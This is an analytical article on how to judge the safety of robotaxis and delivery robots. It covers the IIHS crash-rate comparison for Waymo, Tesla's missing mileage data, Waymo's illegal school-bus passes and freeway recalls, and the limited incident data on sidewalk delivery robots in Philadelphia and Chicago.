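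Waymo counts crashes that were another driver's fault, and injuries to anyone involved, not just its passengers. It also publishes the NHTSA report number of each crash it counted, so a reader who suspects that a crash is missing can look for it in both Waymo's file and NHTSA's.

### How IIHS counted the crashes

Waymo chose its own benchmark, so an outside comparison is valuable. Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) published one in July 2026, using the federal crash list from July 2021 to December 2024.

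The researchers began with 1,692 records from all companies. After they removed duplicates and updates, 977 incidents remained. They then excluded 239 that had happened off public roads, were not really crashes, or involved a car whose automation was off. They also excluded two that had no usable narrative, which left 736.

Most of these incidents were too minor to compare with human drivers' crashes in police files, so the researchers read every narrative and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they discussed the remaining cases. They always counted crashes that opened an airbag and usually excluded those in which somebody complained of pain but left the scene.

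They answered "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79, and kept both groups, for a total of 159, or 22% of the 736. Waymo's cars were in 89 of those 159 crashes, and 64 of those cars had no human driver.

Waymo's driverless cars were in 372 of the 736 crashes. The judgment about how many of those belong in the comparison affects the study's result more than anything else.

| Waymo's driverless crashes included | Number | Crashes per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
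|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| "Yes" and "maybe" | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| "Yes" only | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

The top row is what a reader gets by dividing the number of crashes on the raw federal list by Waymo's miles and comparing the result with police statistics. The comparison is misleading because it includes small scrapes for Waymo but not for human drivers, who report only about half of their crashes.

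### From 64 crashes to 68%

Waymo's cars had 64 crashes in 49.957 million miles without a driver in those years, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 901,525 police-reported crash involvements in about 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million. Waymo's rate was therefore 68% lower.

At 4.06 crashes per million miles, human drivers would have had about 203 crashes over the distance in which Waymo had 64. A count of rare, independent events typically varies by about its square root, which is 8 for a count of 64. Allowing twice that in either direction gives an uncertainty range of 48 to 80 crashes, or 61% to 76% below the human figure. The study's own calculation gives almost the same range, 60% to 75%.

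The comparison is slightly flawed because the overall human rate gives most weight to Phoenix and Los Angeles, where people drove the most miles. Waymo drove more than half its miles in Phoenix but only a tenth in Los Angeles. Applying each city's human rate to Waymo's miles there lowers the expected number of crashes from 203 to 192 and makes the reduction 67%.

### Why the cities differ

I calculated the approximate 95% ranges in this table. They account for chance variation in Waymo's crash counts but not for errors in the figures for human drivers.

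| City | Waymo's miles (millions) | Waymo's crashes | Expected at the local human rate | Difference | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 131 | 76% lower | 66% to 84% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 21 | 71% lower | 37% to 89% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 38 | 35% lower | 4% to 58% lower |
| Austin | 0.56 | 2 | 1.9 | 4% higher | 87% lower to almost four times as high |

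The Austin result says almost nothing about Waymo's safety there. It compares two crashes with an expected 1.9. One crash fewer would have made Waymo's rate 48% lower than the human rate, and one more would have made it 55% higher. Even if Waymo's cars were as safe in Austin as they were overall, they would have two or more crashes in that distance about 16% of the time. (The paper gives the difference as 3%, while IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives 4%. They appear to have rounded at different stages.)

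Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin, about 38 times as far. Waymo reports that its injury crash rate over that distance was 84% below the human benchmark.

Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested that the smaller gap in San Francisco might reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable to the police. The study's injury figures support this. More than half of the human crashes in San Francisco's police files involved an injury, compared with 29% in Phoenix, so the San Francisco files probably omit many minor collisions. Arizona also has a lower damage threshold for police reports, $300 instead of $1,000, which would add minor human crashes to the Phoenix files. Waymo's injury-crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in San Francisco and 81% lower in Phoenix, although these percentages are based on only five and seven Waymo crashes.

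The choice of benchmark can change which city shows the larger gap between robotaxis and human drivers. *Robotaxis in Phoenix have the lowest crash rate among major US cities* (Archer, 2026) reported that a new study had found the widest gap in Phoenix. But in Waymo's latest data on injury crashes, its rate is 71% below the human benchmark in Phoenix and 90% below it in San Francisco. Waymo's rates are similar, at 0.56 and 0.67 per million miles, while the human benchmarks are 1.95 and 6.71. Neither ranking shows that Waymo's cars drive better in one city than in the other.

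### Are the comparisons fair?

One objection is that researchers have to guess which crashes people would have reported. In *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, Hughes (2026) points out that data on automated vehicles are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. Teoh and colleagues agree that their judgments were subjective. But Waymo's crash rate would reach the human rate only if they had wrongly rejected 139 (45%) of the 308 crashes they left out.

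Teoh and colleagues also checked their judgments against signs of police involvement in the reports. Police were involved in 68% of the "yes" crashes, 42% of the "maybe" crashes and 16% of the rejected ones. They take this as a sign that they counted too many crashes for Waymo. I'm less sure, because they rejected a large number of crashes, and 16% of those is still a lot. If the same percentages hold for Waymo's driverless cars, police were involved in about 83 of those cars' crashes, not 64, and the reduction would be 59%. But police may be more likely to get involved in a minor crash when one of the cars has no driver.

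Robotaxis may also look safer because they drive on easier roads. Both comparisons exclude freeway driving by humans, but neither can fully match the streets, speeds and hours that robotaxis drive. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. Waymo's cars are also newer than average, and newer cars have better safety equipment. Comparisons based on insurance claims can partly adjust for this.

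The two benchmarks suggest how much the choice of roads matters. For injury crashes in San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 per million miles, while IIHS uses about 1.3. Waymo's figure covers a smaller, denser area and adds an estimate for unreported crashes, whereas IIHS included Oakland and other surrounding areas. Waymo's method is probably closer to the streets its cars use, but it also makes the cars look much safer. A harsher test compares Waymo's latest injury rate across all cities, 0.67, with the overall human rate in the IIHS study, 1.51. Waymo's rate is still about 55% lower.

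Empty cars also lower the injury figures, because a robotaxi on its way to collect a passenger has nobody inside to hurt. Among the Waymos that crashed in the IIHS study, 81% of the empty ones were in crashes that damaged only property, compared with 55% of the occupied ones. If every Waymo had been occupied and people had been hurt at the occupied cars' rate, I estimate that Waymo's injury-crash rate would have been about 74% below the human rate instead of 81%. Waymo notes that its airbags open whether or not anyone is in the car, and the reduction in airbag crashes is about as large.

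Waymo supplies the mileage figures, and nobody outside the company has to approve them. The IIHS study used 50 million miles. Waymo's true crash rate would equal the human rate only if its cars had driven about 16 million. A threefold exaggeration would be hard to hide from investors and regulators. A smaller one is possible, but it couldn't explain most of the difference between the two crash rates.

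Fatal crashes are still too rare to show whether Waymo's cars have fewer of them than human drivers do. Human drivers in the IIHS study were in about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles, so they would have had about 1.1 over Waymo's 50 million miles. Waymo had none, but a driver with the human rate would also have none about a third of the time. Over 271 million miles, human drivers would have had about six. Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately, because it considers the distance too short for a statistical test. It lists only three crashes with a serious injury or death, so at most three can have been fatal. But a driver with the human rate would have three or fewer about 15% of the time.

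The IIHS study also does not establish whether Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers for pedestrians and cyclists. In the crashes it counted, Waymo's cars hit one pedestrian, while human drivers would have hit about four. Waymo's cars were also in three crashes with cyclists, slightly more than the 2.5 expected of human drivers. Both differences could be due to chance. Waymo's newer figures for both groups are much stronger, but they depend on Waymo's own benchmark.

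Another complaint, made in the title of a Streetsblog USA article, is that the human standard is far too low. Teoh and colleagues also write that having a lower crash rate than humans does not by itself make a driverless car "safe". Britain's draft standard of a careful and competent driver would be more demanding, but nobody records how many miles such drivers cover, so nobody can calculate their crash rate. I think the average driver is the right comparison for a pedestrian who wants to know whether a robotaxi is more dangerous than an ordinary car.

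Both comparisons also measure past performance. The IIHS study ends in 2024, and Waymo's total combines every software version the company has used. Neither covers freeway driving or traffic violations that don't lead to a crash.

### What Tesla has and hasn't published

IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because the other companies published little or no mileage data. Tesla has attracted the most criticism for this, partly because it also used to withhold its crash descriptions.

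Tesla's robotaxi service began in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each with a human safety monitor. By February 2026 Tesla had reported 14 crashes, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). At that time, readers of the federal list could see that a crash had happened but not how. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* reports that, among companies running automated vehicles, only Tesla had redacted every crash narrative in full, as confidential business information.

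That complaint no longer applies to those crashes, because by May 2026 Tesla had released all 17 narratives it had filed. EVWire, which reproduced them, gives an average speed of 5.9 mph and notes that most of the cars had a safety monitor inside. In several cases, another vehicle ran into a stationary Tesla. Electrek concluded that the software was not to blame for most of the crashes, but called a few "genuinely concerning".

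Privately owned Teslas are a separate matter from robotaxis. In September, Lambert (2026) was still trying to trace deaths involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems (*Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*). NHTSA also opened an audit and told Tesla, in *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), that the company had reported numerous crashes several months or more after they happened.

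The missing mileage is still the bigger obstacle. In July 2026 Tesla said its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles without supervision and with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). This total helps, but it doesn't show what Tesla counts as notable. Even if there were no crashes at all, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 8 crashes per million miles, roughly twice the human rate in the IIHS study. An average human driver would drive 380,000 miles without a police-reported crash about one time in five.

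News reports of Tesla's crashes need the same caution. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) describes eight crashes in the two months after Tesla launched its Cybercab service. That would be 40 crashes per million miles if the cars had driven 200,000 miles, but 4 per million if they had driven 2 million. Some of the eight might also be too minor to compare with police-reported crashes by human drivers.

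*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a critical blog post, tries to estimate the missing rate and argues that crashes of both the robotaxis and the driver-assistance system have grown faster than their miles. For driver assistance, it reports that crashes in which airbags deployed rose 186% on city roads and 160% on highways over a year. But city driving, which is harder, also rose from 36% to 42% of the miles, so part of any increase in the overall crash rate could come from that shift. Cars using driver assistance also have a human driver who is supposed to be watching the road, so their crash rate isn't evidence about driverless cars.

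Tesla's favourable figures deserve as much suspicion as its critics' estimates. According to Motorhead, the company advertises nine times fewer major collisions with its driver-assistance system than with human drivers. In a letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey's office (2026) describes "serious statistical problems" with Tesla's safety data. To settle the argument about the robotaxis, the public would need to know how far they drove in each city and whether a safety monitor was on board.

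A company's failure to publish its mileage is only weak evidence that its robotaxis are unsafe. A company with a poor crash rate has a reason to withhold the figure, but a company with a small fleet may also withhold it because its crash rate would be too uncertain to impress anybody.

NHTSA could remove the doubt by requiring every company to report its miles. In May it declined to add this requirement to the current order, saying the order was meant to give early warning of defects, not to produce "apples-to-apples" scorecards. But it plans to replace the order with a permanent regulation, and Honigman's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements* reports that the agency will consider requiring companies to disclose their fleet sizes and mileage. Teoh and colleagues recommend monthly figures for each location, with driverless and supervised miles listed separately. A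 reader could then calculate any company's crash rate, but someone would still have to separate minor scrapes from the kinds of crashes that human drivers report.

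## What do outside cameras and witnesses find that crash rates miss?

Passing a school bus with its stop arm out is illegal in all 50 states, but a robotaxi that does so without hitting anybody does not appear in any crash record. In the autumn of 2025, cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, filmed Waymo's cars doing this about three times every two weeks, while the company's overall crash rate was well below that of human drivers.

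### How Austin found the passes

The case began with a video from Atlanta. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that on 22 September 2025 a driverless Waymo came out of a side street, stopped beside a school bus, then drove around the front of it and down its far side. The car passed close to students who were getting off and went past the bus's extended stop arm, a stop sign that swings out from the side. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October because of this one report. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so NHTSA judged it likely that there had been other incidents. That inference was sound, because a mistake that happened only once in 100 million miles would probably not have been filmed.

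The Atlanta incident prompted the Austin Independent School District to check its own bus footage. The district had installed cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024 to catch drivers who pass illegally, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* says that none of the district's bus drivers had reported a Waymo, but the footage showed several Waymos accelerating past buses while students got on or off. The bus drivers may have been watching the children, or may have stopped noticing illegal passes because thousands of vehicles pass Austin's buses illegally every year.

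FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* describes how the district screens the video. Software flags possible violations and sends the clips to BusPatrol, which supplies the cameras. BusPatrol's staff discard clips that don't appear to show an offence under Texas law, and the district's police decide on the rest. If they find a violation, they mail a citation to the car's registered owner, which in these cases was Waymo. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports that they found 19 violations involving Waymo cars between 19 August, the first day of school, and 14 November.

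This is much better evidence than clips collected from passers-by, because the cameras film whatever goes past and the reviewers apply the same law to Waymo as to everyone else.

### Waymo's fix and the passes that followed

Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the regulator, NHTSA. Waymo programs its cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August, which most cars received in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. As a result, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, and the car drove on to clear the path while the bus's lights were still flashing.

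The fault may not explain every case. Waymo linked 12 citations to it, the earliest from 25 September, but Austin alone had filmed 19 passes by mid-November. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had counted nine passes since May 2025, before the faulty release existed.

Waymo updated its cars in stages from 5 to 17 November, and on 5 November it wrote to the school district that updates were in place. The district's lawyers replied on 20 November, in Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), that Waymo's cars had made five more passes since that letter. In one, a Waymo drove by while a student was still in the road. Some of these cars may not have had the update yet. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m.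 Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and declined.

Four days later Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo about the district's letter to ask whether the company had fixed the problem and, if so, whether it would file a recall (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). On 2 December, Waymo's Safety Board decided to file one. When the company announced the recall, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that high standards meant "recognizing when our behavior should be better" (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). Waymo says its own monitoring picked up the first case in September and its engineers found the cause in October. So the outside cameras may not have been needed to find the fault, but they probably sped up the recall.

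Waymo's cars kept illegally passing school buses after every car had the update. On 1 December, one passed a bus whose red lights had been flashing for nearly a minute, district police said in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses in Texas*. In early December, the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test. The district's cameras then recorded more passes on 11, 13 and 19 December and on 12 January, which brought the total to 24.

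Waymo said it had seen "material improvement" since the update. Excluding holidays, there were five passes in roughly five school weeks, while the earlier rate of 1.5 a week would have produced seven or eight. That is an improvement, but even if the rate had not changed, there would be five or fewer passes about a quarter of the time by chance.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall solved the problem it was meant to solve, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Opening a query does not mean NHTSA has found that the fix failed. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified came after the company said the fix was complete. But the faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the fix, and NHTSA had much longer to collect cases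 afterwards, so most incidents could fall after the fix even if the weekly rate had dropped. Outsiders can't check this because the public version of the filing hides the total, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March.

### What the cameras could not show

On 12 January 2026, a vehicle with an automated driving system passed a school bus that was loading students, for a reason nobody on the street could have seen. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but can't penalise anybody, published a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

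At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped on a road with two lanes in each direction, switched on its red lights and extended its stop arms. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then overtook the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent the message "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance, whose workers advise driverless vehicles from elsewhere. Another car passed the bus before a worker in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo then drove past the extended stop arms, and the car behind it followed.

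A parent on the pavement would have seen a robotaxi stop properly and then, for no apparent reason, drive past children. The software had identified a possible school bus, but a remote worker had given it the wrong answer. Without knowing this, the parent might have concluded that the software couldn't recognise a school bus. The software's design was also at fault if it let a remote worker's answer override flashing lights and a stop arm in plain view. NHTSA had already asked Waymo on 3 December, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), for the criteria that the software and remote workers use to decide whether a car may go.

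The November update changed how the software weighed waiting against blocking the bus, so it may have worked as intended without preventing this pass. A bystander's video can show that the behaviour has happened again, but finding out whether the cause is the same requires the company's records.

### Do human drivers do any better?

People were driving five of the six vehicles that passed that bus. Peña said in January that Waymo's cars encounter school buses thousands of times a week and that the company was confident its performance around them was "superior to human drivers". Blad cites a survey-based estimate from state school-transport directors that American drivers pass school buses illegally 42 million times a year.

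Testing Waymo's claim requires knowing how often each kind of driver meets a stopped bus and how often each fails to stop. The cameras produce citations only for cars that pass. Dividing Austin's 24 passes by Waymo's nationwide encounters would make Waymo look too good, because those passes come from one district. NHTSA asked Waymo how many stopped school buses each of its cars had encountered. Waymo's recall report doesn't include that number, although it mentions that the company's Safety Board considered how often human drivers pass buses.

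Austin's police compared the 24 Waymo violations with more than 7,000 by all vehicles, which puts Waymo's share at about one in 290. If Waymos made up one in 290 of the vehicles that met a stopped bus, they passed illegally about as often as other vehicles did. If they made up only one in 1,000, they passed illegally more than three times as often. The 7,000 may cover a full year, as School Transportation News implies, while the 24 cover five months. If so, Waymo's share of the violations was roughly twice as large.

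Travis Pickford, the district's assistant police chief, said that about 98% of the people who received a citation in the first semester did not receive a second, whereas Waymo kept getting them. The comparison is partly unfair because Waymo is the registered owner of a whole fleet, and any owner with that many cars on the road would be more likely to get a second citation. But Pickford has a point, because Waymo can correct every car at once and so has less excuse than an individual driver for repeating a mistake.

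### How a low crash rate and a repeated violation can both be true

Waymo answered questions about the buses partly by pointing to its low rate of pedestrian injuries. That rate is consistent with the violations because an illegal pass very rarely ends in a collision. NHTSA told FOX 7 that vehicles struck and killed 36 children near school buses from 2014 to 2023. At 42 million illegal passes a year, that is about one death for every 12 million passes. The real risk may be lower, since some of those deaths may not have involved an illegal pass. Even if a pass by a Waymo were 100 times as dangerous, the chance that 24 of them would kill a child would be only about one in 5,000.

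A crash rate is also an average over every mile, and very few of those miles involve a school bus. A fleet could be much worse than human drivers around school buses and still have an excellent average. In Lee and See's terms, trust based on the average lacks specificity.

The same arithmetic partly supports Waymo's refusal to stop driving during school hours. The risk from each pass was small, and some of its passengers would otherwise have travelled with human drivers, who have more injury crashes and also pass school buses. However, a pass is riskier than average when a student is in the road, as one was in November. A company can also reduce this risk while keeping its cars on the road, by having them wait whenever a stop arm is out.

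Safety researcher Phil Koopman has argued that the average crash rate shouldn't settle whether robotaxis are safe. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, he calls the filmed violations the tip of an iceberg, because many places have no cameras on their school buses. That is plausible. The Los Angeles school district told Education Week that it had no documented violations around its buses, but this is reassuring only if someone was recording them. In a reply to a reader, Koopman predicts that people will judge robotaxis incident by incident for years because society will demand it, even if that isn't ideal from a purely utilitarian view.

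### Closed lanes on the freeway

A similar case followed in 2026. In April six Waymos in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs on freeways and into construction zones. On 18 May seven more entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones. Waymo restricted freeway driving, updated its software in June and began returning to freeways on 25 June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The remedy also included more remote assistance for cars that had entered a construction zone.

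*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. The next day, police on Interstate 280 were running a traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back the vehicles behind them. A Waymo tried to get past and briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. A video of this spread widely online.

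On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the DMV's spokesman said the main reason was that the cars had repeatedly entered construction zones "where construction workers, vehicles and equipment are present", and that the traffic break had contributed. The video probably increased the pressure, but the DMV didn't depend on it because the police had seen the event.

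Waymo replied that nobody had been hurt and its cars had hit nothing, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). The school bus incidents also involved no injuries or collisions, so neither problem appeared in the crash figures. The published comparisons with human drivers also leave out freeways. To return to California's freeways, Waymo must give the DMV evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California ban* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company has meanwhile stopped freeway driving in all five areas where it offered it.

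At the end of November Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles, which appears to be its entire driverless fleet. One is for entering closed freeway lanes and the other is for failing to stay stopped when police use hand signals.

### What a recall does and doesn't assure

A recall is a manufacturer's formal notice that its product has a safety defect, which the manufacturer must fix. Waymo owns its cars and can fix a fault by updating the software, sometimes before it files the recall report. The school-bus recall itself changed nothing on the road because all 3,067 vehicles had the update more than three weeks before Waymo submitted its report.

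The recall did give the public a dated account of what had gone wrong, how many cars had the fault and what the company had done about it. Outsiders needed that account to compare the date of the fix with the dates of later passes. A recall also lets NHTSA review whether the remedy was adequate, as it is now doing.

But a recall doesn't mean anyone outside the company has tested the remedy. Passes and lane entries both continued after Waymo had installed one. When NHTSA acknowledged an earlier Waymo recall, for driving into standing water on faster roads, the permanent fix was still under development, and Waymo had limited where its cars could go in bad weather. Waymo is also keeping its cars off freeways as an interim remedy for the closed lanes. Such a restriction may protect people better than new software would, because a car that never enters a freeway can't drive into a closed lane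 there.

The size of a recall is also a poor guide to its seriousness. Waymo's cars share their software, so a fault that has shown up in a dozen of them can lead to a recall of thousands. The number of recalls isn't a good way to compare companies either, because a company that watches its cars closely and reports what it finds may file more recalls than a careless one.

### The limits of a witness's video

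A bystander who films a robotaxi breaking a rule has evidence that the fault exists. What else she can infer depends on how the video came to be recorded and shared. Austin's cameras ran all the time, while a person with a phone usually starts filming when something looks odd, and others share the clip only if it is surprising. Suppose people film and share one in 20 robotaxi mistakes but only one in 2,000 mistakes by human drivers (these figures are invented). Robotaxis could make a hundredth as many mistakes and still appear in as many clips. On 12 January, five human drivers passed the same bus as the Waymo, but only the Waymo came under federal investigation.

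Video clips can't show how often a fault occurs, because nobody films the thousands of times a car waits as it should. Repeated sightings of the same fault are still informative, especially after the company has announced a fix. A few dozen encounters are enough to reveal a common fault, and one that keeps turning up is probably not a freak event.

Fault can be hard to judge even from a clear recording. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a child who had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo says the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The 14 mph figure comes from Waymo's own model, and NHTSA is examining whether the car should have been going more slowly outside a school at drop-off time. A bystander's video could help establish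 the car's speed, but it couldn't show what a careful driver would have done.

A recording is most useful if it starts early and includes the surroundings. The longer Austin recording showed that the Waymo had been the first vehicle to stop for the school bus, which gave investigators a reason to ask what happened between its stopping and pulling away. A ten-second clip starting as it pulled away would have made it look as if the robotaxi had ignored the bus.

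## What can a pedestrian find out about a delivery robot?

A pedestrian who meets a delivery robot can often learn which company runs it and how to complain. It is much harder to find out how many people that company's robots have hit or how far they have driven. No cameras monitor the pavement for delivery robots the way cameras on Austin's school buses film every car that passes them.

### What a robot has to display

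Pennsylvania has some of the clearest rules. Each robot must prominently display the name of the company authorised to run it, its own identification number, and a phone number for reporting accidents, violations and insurance claims, according to FindLaw's *Pennsylvania Statutes Title 75, § 8518. Equipment*. Maryland asks companies to commit to putting a visible mark of the operator and a unique number on every robot, according to the Maryland Department of Transportation's *Personal Delivery Devices*.

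The number matters because the robot has no licence plate. Pennsylvania's transportation department, PennDOT, says in *Bulletin No. 21-02* (2021) that the law counts delivery robots as pedestrians, so they need no title or vehicle registration. According to the North Carolina transportation department's *Fully Autonomous Vehicle Committee Meeting Summary* (2024), police and firefighters at an accident can look up a registered robot's details in an app. A pedestrian can look up the company on a public list in PennDOT's *Apply to Operate a Personal Delivery Device*.

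The list also gives each company's phase. In phase 1, an operator must stay within 30 feet of the robot and keep it in sight. In phase 2, which normally begins after 180 days, the operator can watch from elsewhere. A pedestrian who sees a robot travelling alone can check whether the company has permission to run it that way.

Pennsylvania allows robots to weigh up to 550 pounds without cargo and to travel at up to 12 mph on pavements. Avride's robots in Philadelphia weigh about 150 pounds and travel at up to 5 mph. A robot at both legal limits would hit somebody with about 21 times as much energy as one of Avride's at top speed, so a pedestrian who knows only that a robot is legal knows little about how hard it could hit. The company must carry at least $100,000 of liability insurance per incident, according to OTMA, a Pittsburgh transport association, but a serious injury could cost more.

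Other cities have different rules. Los Angeles City Council (2025) describes a permit system that covers insurance, speed, fleet size, access for disabled people and data-sharing. San Francisco Public Works requires a human operator within 30 feet during testing. Washington, D.C., set a weight limit of 90 pounds in 2018 and later considered raising it to 275 pounds (*Council hearing considers raising sidewalk delivery robot weight limit to 275 pounds*). Toronto banned the robots from pavements and bike lanes in 2021.

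### Ten phone calls in Philadelphia

Avride's robots began delivering Uber Eats orders in Philadelphia on 10 March 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An Uber delivery bot bumped into her* describes how one of them hit Li Gordon-Washington from behind at a street corner at about 7:50 p.m. She kicked it, and she says it came at her once or twice more. She ended up with a scratch.

Reporting the incident took her about ten phone calls and half a day. Uber's representative didn't seem to know that the robots were in Philadelphia. Avride's representative offered to file a report with its insurer, though she wasn't making a claim. The state's consumer protection bureau referred her to the Philadelphia Parking Authority, which regulates Uber's cars but not the robots. The city's 311 line suggested filing a police report, which might have got her the video.

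The right place to complain was PennDOT, which takes complaints about robots by email. Avride had already reported the incident to PennDOT, as companies must do within 24 hours. Avride told the newspaper that the robot had made "minor contact" while completing a turn it had already begun, and that the company had taken steps to make similar incidents less likely. Avride's robots carry a QR code and a phone number for contacting the company, but Avride said it had no public figures on incidents or complaints.

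PennDOT said this was the first such incident officially reported in Pennsylvania. That offers limited reassurance, because the duty to report, in Justia's *Section 8513* (2025), covers only accidents that cause injury, death or property damage. A robot that blocks a doorway or makes somebody step into the road need not appear in the record.

Anyone can roughly estimate how many trips Philadelphia's delivery robots have made. *Philly delivery robots expand to Grubhub and Wonder* (Cuffe, 2026) reports that the city had about eight robots before an expansion in June and about a dozen afterwards, and that Avride's robots average ten trips a day each. That comes to roughly 24,000 trips by late October. But the public can't calculate an incident rate without a current count of incidents. For Tesla's robotaxis, the missing figure is the miles driven, since the public can already count the crashes.

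The state should have figures for both trips and accidents. A company that applies to renew its authorisation must submit each robot's trips over the previous 12 months and a list of accidents that caused injury or damage, according to Justia's *2020 Pennsylvania Consolidated & Unconsolidated Statutes* (2020). Authorisations last a year, and Avride's for Philadelphia dates from September 2025. The law requires PennDOT to publish the list of companies, its policies and any orders from the transportation secretary, but not accident reports or trip totals.

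PennDOT can suspend a company that breaks the reporting rules, and it can revoke a company's authorisation if its robots can't operate safely. According to Counsel Stack, PennDOT can also take the milder step of returning a company to phase 1 after notice and a hearing, so that a person has to accompany each robot again.

Philadelphia itself has less power. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philadelphia lawmakers are skeptical of delivery robots cluttering Center City sidewalks* (2026) reports that cities can't add licensing requirements but can restrict robots where they are a safety hazard. In May one council member proposed a $1,000 surcharge on every robot delivery, which would have effectively ended the service. In October Avride announced it would also deliver for Grubhub. Because one company may carry food for several brands, a pedestrian who wants to complain needs to get the operator's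 name from the robot.

### Chicago's 30,000 miles

Two companies, Coco Robotics and Serve Robotics, operate delivery robots in Chicago under a city pilot programme. *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Bus Shelters in Chicago*, a Chicago Tribune report carried by Government Technology, says that in 2025 the companies reported only a handful of safety incidents over nearly 30,000 miles.

Even a perfect record of that length would be weak evidence. By the rule of three, 30,000 miles without an incident would show only that incidents probably happen less than once per 10,000 miles. The table applies the same rule to two other records. *Pilot results* (Carey, 2022) found no reported pedestrian safety incidents in 3,000 trips during robot trials in Pittsburgh, Miami-Dade County, Detroit and San Jose. Coco claims to have covered more than a million miles across all its cities. The last column is for a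 hypothetical fleet of 100 robots, each making ten one-mile trips a day.

| Record | Length | Highest rate that a clean record would leave open | What that rate would mean for the imagined fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials in four US areas | 3,000 trips | 1 incident per 1,000 trips | One a day |
| Coco and Serve in Chicago, 2025 | Nearly 30,000 miles | 1 per 10,000 miles | One every 10 days |
| Coco in all its cities | 1 million miles | 1 per 333,000 miles | One every 11 months |

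Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, argues that the robots make the city safer because each robot trip replaces a car trip. This is plausible for people who would have been in the car's way, but people on the pavement were already fairly safe from delivery cars and now have to share the space with robots. Testing the argument would require injury rates per delivery for robots and human couriers.

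### A disputed injury

A 33-year-old man told the Tribune that he tripped over a Serve robot in Chicago while trying to catch a bus in the autumn of 2025, and needed stitches and a tetanus shot. Serve said that he "simply walked away" with no visible marks, but that it later processed a claim for him. Both accounts could be true, since a cut may not be obvious on video. If this was the only injury in those 30,000 miles, the true rate could still be as high as one per 6,300 miles.

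For *Hundreds of Chicago residents sign petition to pause robot delivery pilot program*, CBS News interviewed Anthony Jonas, who stumbled over a robot when he turned a corner after leaving his apartment. The flag meant to make the robot visible cut his eyelid, and he too needed stitches. A reader of the two news reports can't tell whether this was the same accident or a second one. A public list of accidents with case numbers would settle that.

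Delivery robot companies in Chicago must report injuries to the city under their permits, and two city departments review the companies' monthly reports, according to WBEZ Chicago's *Inside the debate behind Chicago's food delivery robots* (2026). Josh Robertson, a resident who started a petition about the robots, wants the city to publish its safety and accessibility data and hold a hearing. His petition has collected more than 1,000 incident reports.

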